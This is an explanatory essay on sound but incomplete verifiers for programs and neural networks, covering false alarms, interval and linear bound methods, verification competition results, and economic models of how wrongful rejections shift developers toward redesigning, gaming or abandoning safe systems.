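# Conservative verifiers that reject safe systems, and the incentives they create

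## What it means for a verifier to be sound but incomplete

A verifier is a procedure that examines a system and accepts or rejects it with respect to a stated property. The system might be a computer program, a neural network or the control software of an aircraft. The property is a claim about the system's behaviour, such as that the program never divides by zero, or that the network's answer stays the same when a few pixels of a picture change. Some verifiers are so common that programmers hardly notice them. A Java compiler, for example, rejects a program that stores text where a number belongs, even if that line would never run. Others are specialised tools. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, lists these as an integral part of developing safety-critical software for aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear plants and cars.

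A verifier can accept a system that violates the property, which is a miss, or reject one that satisfies it, which is a false alarm. Much of the literature calls these false negatives and false positives. A verifier is sound if it has no misses, and incomplete if it fails to accept some systems that satisfy the property.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System satisfies the property** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (an incomplete verifier has some) |
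| **System violates the property** | Miss (a sound verifier has none) | Correct rejection |

Acceptance by a sound but incomplete verifier amounts to a proof that the system satisfies the property. A rejection means either that the system violates the property or that the verifier failed to prove that it doesn't, and the developer often cannot tell which. Urban's lectures therefore label the possible answers of one large family of such tools "yes" and "unknown".

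*Program Analysis* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of an analyser that tracks only whether each number in a program is odd or even. One function takes any whole number x, computes 12x + 99, and asserts that the result is odd. The analyser proves this for every input, because an even number times any whole number is even, and even plus odd is odd. Another function computes x + x and asserts that the result is even, which is always true. But the analyser treats x as "unknown", and its rule for addition doesn't take into account that both terms are the same number. The sum is therefore also "unknown", and the analyser raises an alarm about a correct program.

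Few safety checks outside computer science are sound in this strict sense, but many are designed to tolerate more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Any check designed this way can be called a "conservative check", whether or not anyone has proved it sound.

### Two opposite uses of "sound"

The technical literature swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete", sometimes within the work of a single publisher. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute maintains a widely used standard for secure programming in C. The current version of its page *Tool Selection and Validation* calls an analyser "complete" if it cannot miss a violation and "sound" if it cannot raise a false alarm. An older version of the page reverses these definitions.

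The confusion arises because the errors that soundness rules out depend on what a tool claims. In logic, a system is sound if everything it proves is true, and the computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis likewise calls a program analysis sound if its claims imply the truth. A false output is a missed bug if the tool claims "this program is safe", but a false alarm if it claims "here is a bug". People who build bug finders tend to think in terms of the second claim, so Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, calls real bugs "sound" and false alarms "unsound". Kalhauge, in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a university course on program analysis, points out that a sound analysis for rejecting buggy programs is a complete analysis for finding bugs.

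From here on, "sound" means no misses and "complete" means no false alarms. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (Xie, Naik et al., 2005) likewise uses "soundness" to mean the ability to detect every possible error of a certain class.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and undecidable if no single mechanical procedure gives the right answer for every program in finite time. Any automatic verifier that accepts all programs and checks such a property must therefore sometimes miss a violation, raise a false alarm or fail to finish.

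The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a procedure always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it loops forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist. Kalhauge extends the point to other properties with a two-line program. The first line runs a computation that might not finish, and the second fires nuclear missiles. A verifier that could always determine whether such a program fires the missiles could also determine whether the computation finishes, which no procedure can do in general.

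The theorem applies only to procedures that must handle every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to verify, and a neural network of fixed size can in principle be verified exactly, though doing so often takes too much computation. Any one of the three goals is also trivial to meet on its own. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything never raises a false alarm. The interesting choices lie between these extremes. OPLSS's *Program Analysis* (2023), the notes from Sukyoung Ryu's lectures at a summer school on programming languages, compares the main kinds of tool by what each one lacks.

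| Kind of tool | How it works | What its designers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the program on chosen inputs | Soundness |
| Assisted proving | A person guides a proof and a computer checks it | Automation |
| Model checking of a finite model | Searches every state of a simplified model of the program | Nothing, for the model; the real program may differ |
| Conservative static analysis | Examines the code without running it and covers every possible behaviour | Completeness |
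| Bug finding | Searches the code for likely mistakes | Soundness and completeness, on purpose |

Testing is useful because a failed test usually exposes a real fault and shows which input triggered it. But a test suite covers only finitely many inputs. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* (2026) stresses that code can therefore pass every test and still fail on an input the suite leaves out.

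Assisted proving can let a skilled user with enough time avoid false alarms. But the proof checker still rejects a correct program until the developer supplies a proof, so avoiding the false alarm takes extra work. Xie and colleagues expected most practical sound systems to require some of this work by asking programmers to annotate their code, since a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into one that can be solved quickly.

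Sound verifiers raise more false alarms than testing does. SEI gives the usual reason for accepting them: a missed flaw can leave the user with a false sense of security, so most tools err on the side of caution. Xie and colleagues are more reserved. They weigh three drawbacks against each other: missed bugs, computing time and the hours users spend on spurious warnings. They think it makes no sense to ask whether soundness is good or bad without naming the application. They predicted that sound tools would catch on where soundness has almost no drawbacks, and where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. On that reasoning, the more dangerous people believe a technology to be, the more false alarms they should accept.

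### The specification gap

Soundness is relative to the stated property. For example, a network that labels every picture "stop sign" satisfies any requirement that small changes to a picture must not change the label. A sound verifier for that requirement will correctly accept the network, even though it would be unsafe to use in a car. The specification gap is the difference between the property a verifier checks and the safety that people care about.

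A case from 2026 shows the gap in careful work. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a standard data compression library, together with proofs of correctness in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another AI agent tried to break the result with more than 105 million automatically generated test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, a remarkable result for software of this type, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the program that reads archive files, which had no theorems about it. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other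 bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and every proof assumes is correct. The runtime bug is strictly a false assumption rather than a missing property, though the distinction probably matters little to a user whose machine crashes.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because on its own it would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Such weak specifications are common. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey reported on the blog Proofs and Intuitions in May 2026 that about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) similarly argues that nearly all AI-written specifications cover weak properties and leave out the subtle ones that matter.

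The verifier is software and can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug, since patched, that let Lean mark a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such failures are far rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong.

A property can also forbid harmless things, and then even a perfect verifier will reject harmless systems. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) traced the causes of 350 errors that the developers of three Java checkers had confirmed and fixed, 270 of them false positives and 80 false negatives. In 21 cases, or 6%, the checker's written rule was itself at fault. One rule was meant to discourage programmers from managing threads directly, but its designers mistakenly extended it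 to Runnable, a different Java feature. Developers also call such a warning a false positive, but by the definitions above it is a correct verdict on a badly chosen property. Removing it requires changing the rule, whereas a false alarm can be removed with a more precise verifier.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

Even if the property is right and the verifier is flawless, a rejection may be weak evidence of danger. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 950 are safe, meaning they satisfy the property. The verifier is sound, so it rejects all 50 unsafe systems. It is also incomplete, and rejects 190 (20%) of the safe ones.

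| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

All 760 accepted systems are safe. Of the 240 rejected systems, 190 are also safe, so 79% of the rejections are false alarms. A rejection raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 5% to about 21%, but the system is still much more likely to be safe than unsafe.

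In general, if a share *s* of all systems is safe and the verifier rejects a share *f* of the safe ones, then false alarms make up *sf* / (*sf* + 1 − *s*) of all rejections. If developers improve so that 990 of the 1,000 systems are safe, and the verifier stays the same, it rejects 198 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, so 95% of its rejections are false alarms. The safer an industry's systems become, the less reason its members have to believe a rejection. In the original example, the verifier's designers would have to cut the rejection rate for safe systems from 20% to about 5% to bring false alarms down to half of all rejections.

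These figures are invented but not extreme. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wedyan and colleagues in which 96% of the warnings from static checkers were spurious when measured against known faults. Those checkers were ordinary bug finders, which also miss many faults, so they were not sound either.

A developer who receives one of the 240 rejections can reasonably suspect that the verifier is wrong, especially after months of testing without a failure. But the developers of the 50 unsafe systems get the same verdict, and they too may have clean test results and feel confident. Developers who believe a rejection is wrong can ignore it, game the check, redesign the system until the verifier accepts it, or get the check changed, and much depends on which they choose.

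## How false alarms arise in checking programs and neural networks

Sound verifiers raise false alarms mainly because they examine a simplified description of a system instead of the system itself. The description is an over-approximation, which covers every real behaviour of the system and some impossible ones. If every behaviour in the description satisfies the property, the system does too. But the verifier has to reject the system if any behaviour in the description violates the property, because it can't distinguish real behaviours from impossible ones.

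### Checking a program with ranges

Patrick and Radhia Cousot worked out the general theory of such descriptions in the 1970s and called it abstract interpretation. The analyser that tracks only whether each number is odd or even is one example. A more useful analyser replaces each number with a range and applies every instruction to the whole range.

Suppose a program reads a whole number n from 0 to 10, computes k from n, and divides 60 by k. The property to check is that the program never divides by zero.

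| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| Read n | n is in [0, 10] |
| If n is 5 or more, set k = n − 4 | k is in [1, 6] on this branch |
| Otherwise, set k = n − 6 | k is in [−6, −2] on this branch |
| The two branches meet | k is in [−6, 6] |
| Compute 60 / k | The range contains 0, so the verifier rejects |

The program is safe because k is always between −6 and −2 or between 1 and 6. The merged range also includes the gap between the two branches, which contains zero. The method is still sound because the range at every step contains every value the variable can have, so a range without zero would have proved the division safe for every input.

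### Sources of imprecision

The verifier could have avoided this false alarm by analysing the two branches separately. But a program with 30 such two-way splits in a row has over a billion possible paths. Practical verifiers therefore merge paths, or set a limit on how much they analyse and reject any program that exceeds it.

Ranges also lose the relations between variables, much as the odd-and-even analyser did when it added x to itself. If n is in [0, 10] and the program sets m = n, range arithmetic puts n − m in [−10, 10], although n − m is always 0. More detailed descriptions can store facts such as "m equals n", but they take more memory and time.

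Loops can also cause false alarms. For example, a loop might start with i = 0 and s = 0 and add 1 to both while i is below 10, so that both end at 10. A verifier that merges the ranges after each pass finds s in [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on, and with some loops this would never stop. Verifiers usually solve this by widening, which means jumping to a range that further passes cannot enlarge, here from 0 to infinity. The verifier can then use the loop's condition to lower the upper bound of i to 10. No condition mentions s, so s stays unbounded, and the verifier raises a false alarm if the program later uses s as a position in a list of 11 items.

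Huang (2025) reports in *ePass* that the Linux kernel's verifier rejects some safe programs because the number of times a loop runs depends on data, or because the verifier cannot follow how the program computes a position in a list.

### A small neural network in full

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, plus a simple non-linear function that it applies to each neuron's result. The most common choice is ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier can carry ranges of values through these operations as it does for a program. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

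Consider a network that takes one number x between −1 and 1 and computes:

- a = ReLU(x + 1)
- b = ReLU(x)
- y = a − b

The property is that y is always greater than −0.5. If x is negative, then b = 0 and y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is zero or positive, then y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1], so the network satisfies the property by a margin of at least 0.5.

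**Intervals.** Since x is in [−1, 1], x + 1 is in [0, 2], so a is in [0, 2] and b is in [0, 1]. The smallest a minus the largest b is −1, and the largest a minus the smallest b is 2, so the verifier computes y in [−1, 2] and rejects. For y to be −1, x would have to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

**Linear bounds.** A more precise verifier keeps x in its formulas. The first neuron's input x + 1 is never negative here, so a = x + 1 exactly. The second neuron's input can have either sign. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. It follows that

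y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0,

and the verifier accepts. For any input range [l, u] that contains zero in its interior, the corresponding line is u(x − l)/(u − l).

An upper limit on y requires a line below ReLU. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 will do, and it gives y ≤ 2 − α. The best choice, α = 1, gives the exact limit of 1, while α = 0 gives a looser limit of 2. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search.

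Plain intervals are also enough if the verifier splits the input range at zero and checks each half separately. For x in [−1, 0], a is in [0, 1] and b is 0, so y is in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], a is in [1, 2] and b is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 2]. Both ranges for y are above −0.5.

A developer could instead rewrite the network as y = 1 − ReLU(−x), which gives the same output for every x from −1 to 1. Since −x is in [−1, 1], ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1], and so is y. Plain interval analysis accepts this version without splitting.

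| Method | Range found for y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, original network | [−1, 2] | Reject |
| Linear bounds, best lines | [0, 1] | Accept |
| Intervals, split at x = 0 | [0, 2] | Accept |
| Intervals, rewritten network | [0, 1] | Accept |

An incomplete verifier's verdict therefore depends on how a system is written as well as on what it does. The verifier could pass one developer's network and reject another's, even though the two networks behave identically on every allowed input.

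The verdict also depends on the system's safety margin. The interval method puts the lowest value of y at −1, when the true minimum is 0. This error is harmless if the property only requires y to exceed −1.5. The error also shrinks as the range of inputs narrows. For x between −r and r, where r is at most 1, intervals give y ≥ 1 − 2r, so they accept the original network whenever r is below 0.75. Systems that are only just safe, or that must be safe under a wide range of conditions, are the most likely to cause false alarms.

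Much better verifiers also fail when a network contains enough of the same pattern. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose safety they could prove by hand. In one design, pairs of neurons receive the same signal s, with a constant b added for one neuron and a smaller constant c for the other. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can never be negative, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately may conclude that it can. The small network above is a single such pair, with b = 1 and c = 0. Of five leading verifiers, the best two proved 36 of the 46 test cases within ten minutes per case, and the worst proved 31.

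Whether a safe network passes also depends on the verifier. In another of Troxell and colleagues' designs, at least one neuron in each pair is always active. The verifier PyRAT proved all 14 of these cases, while Marabou proved two.

Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that turns a network into an equivalent one with more neurons whose sign is ambiguous. In the previous year's competition, the best tool settled 77.7% of a test set built with ReluSplitter, and the runner-up settled 35%.

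### Local robustness

Altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice can change an image classifier's answer. Much of the work on verifying networks therefore concerns local robustness, the property that small changes to a particular input never change the network's answer.

Let f_k(x) be the score the network gives class k for input x, and let x₀ be an input whose correct class is c. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if class c gets the highest score for every x whose entries each differ from the corresponding entries of x₀ by at most ε. For a colour picture, ε = 2/255 means that each pixel's red, green and blue values may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

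The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = f_c(x) − max f_k(x), taken over all k ≠ c.

The network is robust at x₀ if the smallest margin over all allowed x is positive. Finding that minimum exactly is hard, so an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound L on it. If L is positive, the verifier has proved robustness. If L is zero or negative, either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose.

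*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example with a picture of a handwritten 8. With a loose bound, the verifier couldn't rule out an allowed change that would put the score for "2" ahead of the score for "8" by 0.0355, so it failed to certify the picture. A tighter version of the same method, applied to the same network and picture, proved that "8" stays ahead of "2" by at least 0.1793 under every allowed change.

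Interval bounds can be far looser than this. Each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges. Each neuron adds up the widths of its input ranges, multiplied by the size of their weights, so contributions that would cancel out in the actual network add up. In 16 cases involving networks that recognise handwritten digits, Troxell and colleagues found that the interval bound was below the smallest margin in their samples by at least 200,000 times that margin.

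An attack searches for an allowed change that makes the network err, and its successes set an upper limit on the share of inputs that are robust. If a verifier certifies 60% of inputs and attacks succeed on 25%, the true share of robust inputs lies between 60% and 75%. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 15% are false alarms.

### Branch and bound

The split at x = 0 is a small case of branch and bound, the main route from an incomplete verifier to a complete one. The procedure has four steps:

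1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over all allowed inputs. If it is positive, accept.
2. Search for an input with a negative margin. If there is one, reject and report it as a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the matter, divide the problem in two, either by cutting the range of inputs or by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately.
4. Repeat the procedure on each part until every part has a proof or one of them yields a counterexample.

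Once the verifier has fixed the on-or-off state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function on that part of the inputs, and a computer can find its minimum exactly. Branch and bound therefore always reaches the right answer, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. But a network with n ambiguous neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Good bounds let the verifier settle many of these combinations at once.

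Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on combining this approach with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

Better engineering is unlikely to make exact verification fast on every network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether all such problems can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

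One of the 2025 competition's test sets shows where the difficulty comes from. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, turned logic puzzles called 3-SAT into neural networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the single neuron ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) outputs 0 when this condition holds and 1 when it fails. More neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always determine whether such a network can produce a certain output could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and 3-SAT is itself NP-hard.

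NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many networks that people want to use may be much easier to verify. In 2025, three tools settled all 100 of Manino's puzzles.

### How often verifiers run out of time

In practice, every complete verifier has a time limit and returns "unknown" when it reaches that limit. If acceptance requires a proof, a timeout on a robust input is a false alarm, so the time limit makes the verifier incomplete.

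α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, had about 100 seconds for each instance in the sets below. An instance counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Test set | Parameters in the network | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (avoiding aircraft collisions) | 13,000 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% |
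| TinyImageNet (small pictures) | 3.6 million | 87.5% |

The ACAS Xu result is real progress, because the original verification runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. The tool can probably do better than the figures for the other sets suggest, since the sets' designers had removed instances that a basic linear method could prove. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, as the vision transformers were the hardest of these sets for α,β-CROWN even though they are far smaller than the image classifiers below them in the table.

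Another tool, NNV, appeared to do much better on CIFAR-100, with proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, but 19 of those proofs counted as wrong when the organisers accepted counterexamples that were correct to within a millionth. The errors may come from a statistical method that NNV's developers had added for larger networks. That method offers only probabilistic guarantees, so if it caused the errors, NNV had avoided timeouts by giving up soundness.

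Longer time limits help but don't solve the problem. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each check. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%, even though the developers had trained these networks to be easy to verify.

Timeouts could also distort comparisons between networks. On the CIFAR-10 image set with ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% of inputs for one network and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider network, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true share of robust inputs could be as high as 72.6% for the first network and 74.6% for the second, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified share.

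How many cases a verifier can prove also depends on the kind of change the property allows. *FocusBranch* (2026) tests robustness when an attacker may alter a few pixels in any way. With time limits of 30 to 60 minutes, its method proved 99.8% of the candidate cases for three altered pixels and 98.8% for four, but only 86.6% for five.

Rounding also causes false alarms. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so a calculation near the boundary between safe and unsafe can fall on the wrong side. Troxell and colleagues computed the exact radius up to which certain networks were robust, then ran verifiers at a radius 0.1% smaller. Several wrongly reported that the networks were not robust. The team also found a bug, since corrected, that caused one popular verifier to accept networks that were not robust. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property being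 checked on one type of hardware but not on another.

### Robust networks that fail the wrong verifier

A loose bound affects some robust networks more than others. Maleki and Adibi compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One network's developers had made it robust by training it against a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities like those in the worked example. The other's developers had used a semidefinite relaxation, which also tracks products of neuron values and so captures more of how neurons depend on each other.

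Maleki and Adibi then checked both networks with a linear verifier and with a semidefinite verifier that neither developer had used in training. They allowed each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the brightness scale.

| | Network trained with a linear relaxation | Network trained with a semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the linear verifier | 82% | 42% |
| Certified by the semidefinite verifier | 88% | 88% |
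| Successful attacks | 12% | 10% |

The two networks are equally robust as measured by the tighter, semidefinite verifier, but the second appears half as robust as the first under the linear verifier. The linear verifier fails to certify 58% of the second network's inputs. At least 79% of those rejections (46 of the 58 percentage points) are false alarms, because the semidefinite verifier proved those inputs robust.

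These are small networks on an easy task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger networks. Its direction is less surprising, because training against a particular relaxation favors weights on which that relaxation is tight, while training a network to be robust in some other way does not. Developers who use certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust, usually train with loose interval bounds, while complete verifiers use tighter ones, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

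Using the tighter verifier everywhere would take a lot of computing time. The semidefinite verifier averaged about five and a half hours per input on a six-core processor, while the linear one took so little time that Maleki and Adibi left it out of their comparison. The tighter method also doesn't always certify more in practice. In another of their tests, the semidefinite verifier certified only 22% of inputs on its own, partly because its calculations often failed to converge. Running the linear verifier first raised the total to 36%, and at most 48% of the inputs could have been robust.

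The choice of verifier therefore affects which safe designs pass, as well as how many. If a regulator had required the linear verifier to certify 80% of inputs, the first network would have passed and the second would have failed. The second network's developer would have had good reason to retrain it, even though attacks succeeded against it slightly less often than against the first.

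## How wrongful rejection changes what a developer gains from being safe

A developer who expects a verifier to reject a safe system has less reason to build one. Economists have studied the same effect in courts, which sometimes punish innocent people, and their model needs only small changes to describe approval by a verifier.

### The deterrence inequality

Suppose that someone could gain g by committing an offence that carries a fine f. The court fines an innocent person with probability e₁ (a false alarm) and lets a guilty person off with probability e₂ (a miss). The expected fine is (1 − e₂)f for an offender and e₁f for a person who obeys the law. Someone who cares only about expected money therefore obeys if the difference is larger than the gain:

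f(1 − e₁ − e₂) > g.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) credits this result to the economist Ivan Png, who published it in 1986. If f = 100, e₂ = 0.2 and the court never fines innocent people, the law deters every offence worth less than 80 to the offender. If e₁ rises to 0.3, the limit falls to 50, even though the court still catches the same share of offenders. Letting another 30% of all offenders go free instead would also lower the limit to 50.

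Fining an innocent person and letting an offender escape weaken deterrence equally only if people are neutral about risk. An innocent person pays the fine out of existing wealth, while an offender also has the proceeds of the offence. Most people feel a loss more when they have less money, so the wrongful fine should weaken deterrence more.

Rizzolli and Stanca tested these predictions on 192 students in Milan. Each student chose whether to steal 10 euros from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the money but risked a 10-euro fine, and students who didn't steal were sometimes fined the same amount by mistake. Everyone knew the probabilities in advance. In the first experiment, 48 students faced every combination of errors. In the second, 144 students made one choice each.

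| Honest students fined | Thieves who escape the fine | Stole, first experiment | Stole, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% | – |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% | – |
| 0% | 50% | 81.3% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

Both errors made theft much more common, and wrongful fines increased it somewhat more. The difference was only marginally significant in the first experiment but clearer in the second. This difference seems to come from the students' wealth. The students in the table started with 10 euros. When others started with nothing and thieves had a 50% chance of escaping, 94.4% stole. When students started with 20 euros and honest ones had a 50% chance of a fine, 77.8% stole. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign that the injustice of a wrongful fine had an effect of its own.

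The jump from 29% to around 80% probably exaggerates how sensitive people are to errors in general. The fine equalled the gain from theft, so a purely selfish student would have been indifferent between stealing and not stealing if there were no errors, and any chance of error made stealing the better choice. When the penalty is many times the gain, the same error rates might change few decisions.

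A larger experiment found the two errors about equally harmful. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, had 390 economics students in Copenhagen divide 20 points between themselves and a shared fund. A heavy fine for keeping points, applied without errors, raised contributions from 24% to 86% of the points. Error rates of 25% or 50% cut contributions by 23% to 42% across the heavier and lighter fines. In almost every version, students earned less under the error-prone fines than they had at the start with no fines. The fines went to the experimenter and helped nobody in the group, so this last result wouldn't carry over to a check that prevents serious harm.

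### From punishment to approval

For a developer, the penalty is the loss of approval. Let approval be worth V, and let a safe design cost c more than an unsafe one. The verifier rejects safe systems at rate A and accepts unsafe ones at rate B. A safe design then brings the developer (1 − A)V − c on average, and an unsafe one brings BV. Building safely pays better if

(1 − A − B)V > c.

This is the deterrence inequality again, with V in place of the fine and c in place of the gain from the offence.

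Suppose approval is worth V = 10 to a developer, a safe design costs c = 3 more to build than an unsafe one, and the verifier approves a fraction B = 0.1 of unsafe systems. If the verifier rejects half of all safe systems (A = 0.5), a safe design brings 5 − 3 = 2 and an unsafe one brings 1, so the developer builds safely. If it rejects 65% of safe systems, the safe design brings only 0.5, and the developer does better with the unsafe one. The unsafe design becomes the better choice once A exceeds 0.6, even though the verifier is just as good at catching unsafe systems as before.

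A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system (B = 0), so submitting one can't be profitable, however many false alarms there are. But if the false-alarm rate A exceeds 0.7, a safe design earns too little to cover its extra cost, and the developer leaves the market. The public then loses safe products but doesn't get unsafe ones, at least if nobody can sell without approval.

That protection depends on how well the verified property captures safety. If "unsafe" means unsafe in the sense people care about, the specification gap makes B positive even for a sound verifier, and false alarms can again lead developers to choose unsafe designs.

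Many checks can reduce misses only by raising more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 developers have extra costs spread evenly between 0 and 10, and V is still 10. The table compares an original check with two stricter ones.

| Check | A | B | Developers who build safely | Safe systems accepted | Unsafe systems accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.10 | 700 | 560 | 30 |
| Far fewer misses | 0.40 | 0.02 | 580 | 348 | 8 |
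| Slightly fewer misses | 0.50 | 0.08 | 420 | 210 | 46 |

Both stricter checks lead some developers to stop building safely. The first still reduces the number of unsafe systems on the market, because it catches nearly all of them. The second increases that number by half, even though it catches a larger share of unsafe systems than the original check did. A regulator who looked only at the miss rate would count the second check as an improvement.

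### Redesigning, gaming or leaving

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer has one chance at approval and no other options. But a developer whose safe system is rejected can redesign it, game the check, or leave, perhaps for a market that doesn't require approval. If the check is only advisory, the developer can leave by ignoring it and lose almost nothing. Programmers often ignore warnings in this way.

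Suppose redesigning a safe system costs r and always works. Gaming costs 1 and succeeds with probability p, so it brings 10p − 1. Leaving brings 2. The developer can't recover the money already spent on the safe design, so it compares only these amounts.

| Cost of redesign | Chance that gaming works | Redesign brings | Gaming brings | Leaving brings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 6 | 5 | 2 | Redesign |
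| 6 | 60% | 4 | 5 | 2 | Game |
| 6 | 20% | 4 | 1 | 2 | Redesign |
| 9 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 | Leave |

The developer redesigns if r is less than V minus the larger of the other two amounts. Making gaming harder therefore leads more developers to redesign only if r is low enough. Otherwise, it drives them out.

These options also affect the earlier decision about whether to build safely. Developers of unsafe systems can game or leave too. If the better of those two options is worth W to either kind of developer, and redesign is too expensive, building safely pays if

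(1 − A − B)(V − W) > c.

With A = 0.5, B = 0.1 and c = 3, a developer who can only leave (W = 2) still builds safely, because the left side is 3.2, which is greater than c. If gaming raises W to 5, rejection hurts the developer less, so the left side falls to 2 and the developer builds the unsafe system.

Redesign has the opposite effect, because it helps only developers whose systems are already safe. Suppose again that gaming doesn't work and leaving brings 2, but that a safe developer can redesign at a cost of 4. After a rejection, the developer then gets 6 instead of 2, and the benefit of building safely rises from 3.2 to 5.2. So a regulator who can't reduce false alarms can still protect the incentive to build safely by making redesign cheaper.

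### Who gets examined

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, argue that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence less than the standard inequality implies. Many trials happen only because someone was harmed, and people who obey the law cause harm less often, so they are seldom in court to be wrongly convicted.

Suppose an offender has a 50% chance of facing trial and a law-abiding person has a 1% chance. With f = 100, e₂ = 0.2 and no wrongful convictions, the law deters offences worth up to 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. If the court convicts 30% of the innocent people it tries, the limit falls by only 0.01 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.3, to 39.7. The same error rate lowered the limit by 30 in the original example.

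This objection applies to a regulator who investigates only after an accident or a complaint. Developers of safe products would then rarely be examined, so a high false-alarm rate would do little to discourage them. The objection mostly doesn't apply to mandatory checks, which examine every applicant, or to random spot checks, which are equally likely to examine safe and unsafe systems.

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that the risk of being convicted through mistaken identity doesn't directly encourage crime. A court might convict someone of a stranger's bank robbery whether or not that person also robs a bank. In an approval process, the closest equivalent is a cost that falls on every applicant, such as a fee. It lowers the return from safe and unsafe designs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, though it may lead developers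 to leave.

Random rejections reduce the benefit of building safely, because a safe developer loses more from them than an unsafe one does. Suppose a verifier runs out of time on 20% of all submissions, safe or unsafe, and counts each timeout as a rejection. If A = 0.5 and B = 0.1 for the submissions that don't time out, the benefit of building safely falls from 4 to 3.2.

### Verifiers that developers can run themselves

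Developers can often run a software verifier as many times as they like, whereas a court usually decides a case once, and a defendant can't try out different versions of an act to see which ones it punishes. A verifier is also typically deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same verdict on the same system. The chance of a false alarm for any particular design is then either 0 or 1, and the rate A describes only what a developer expects before the first run.

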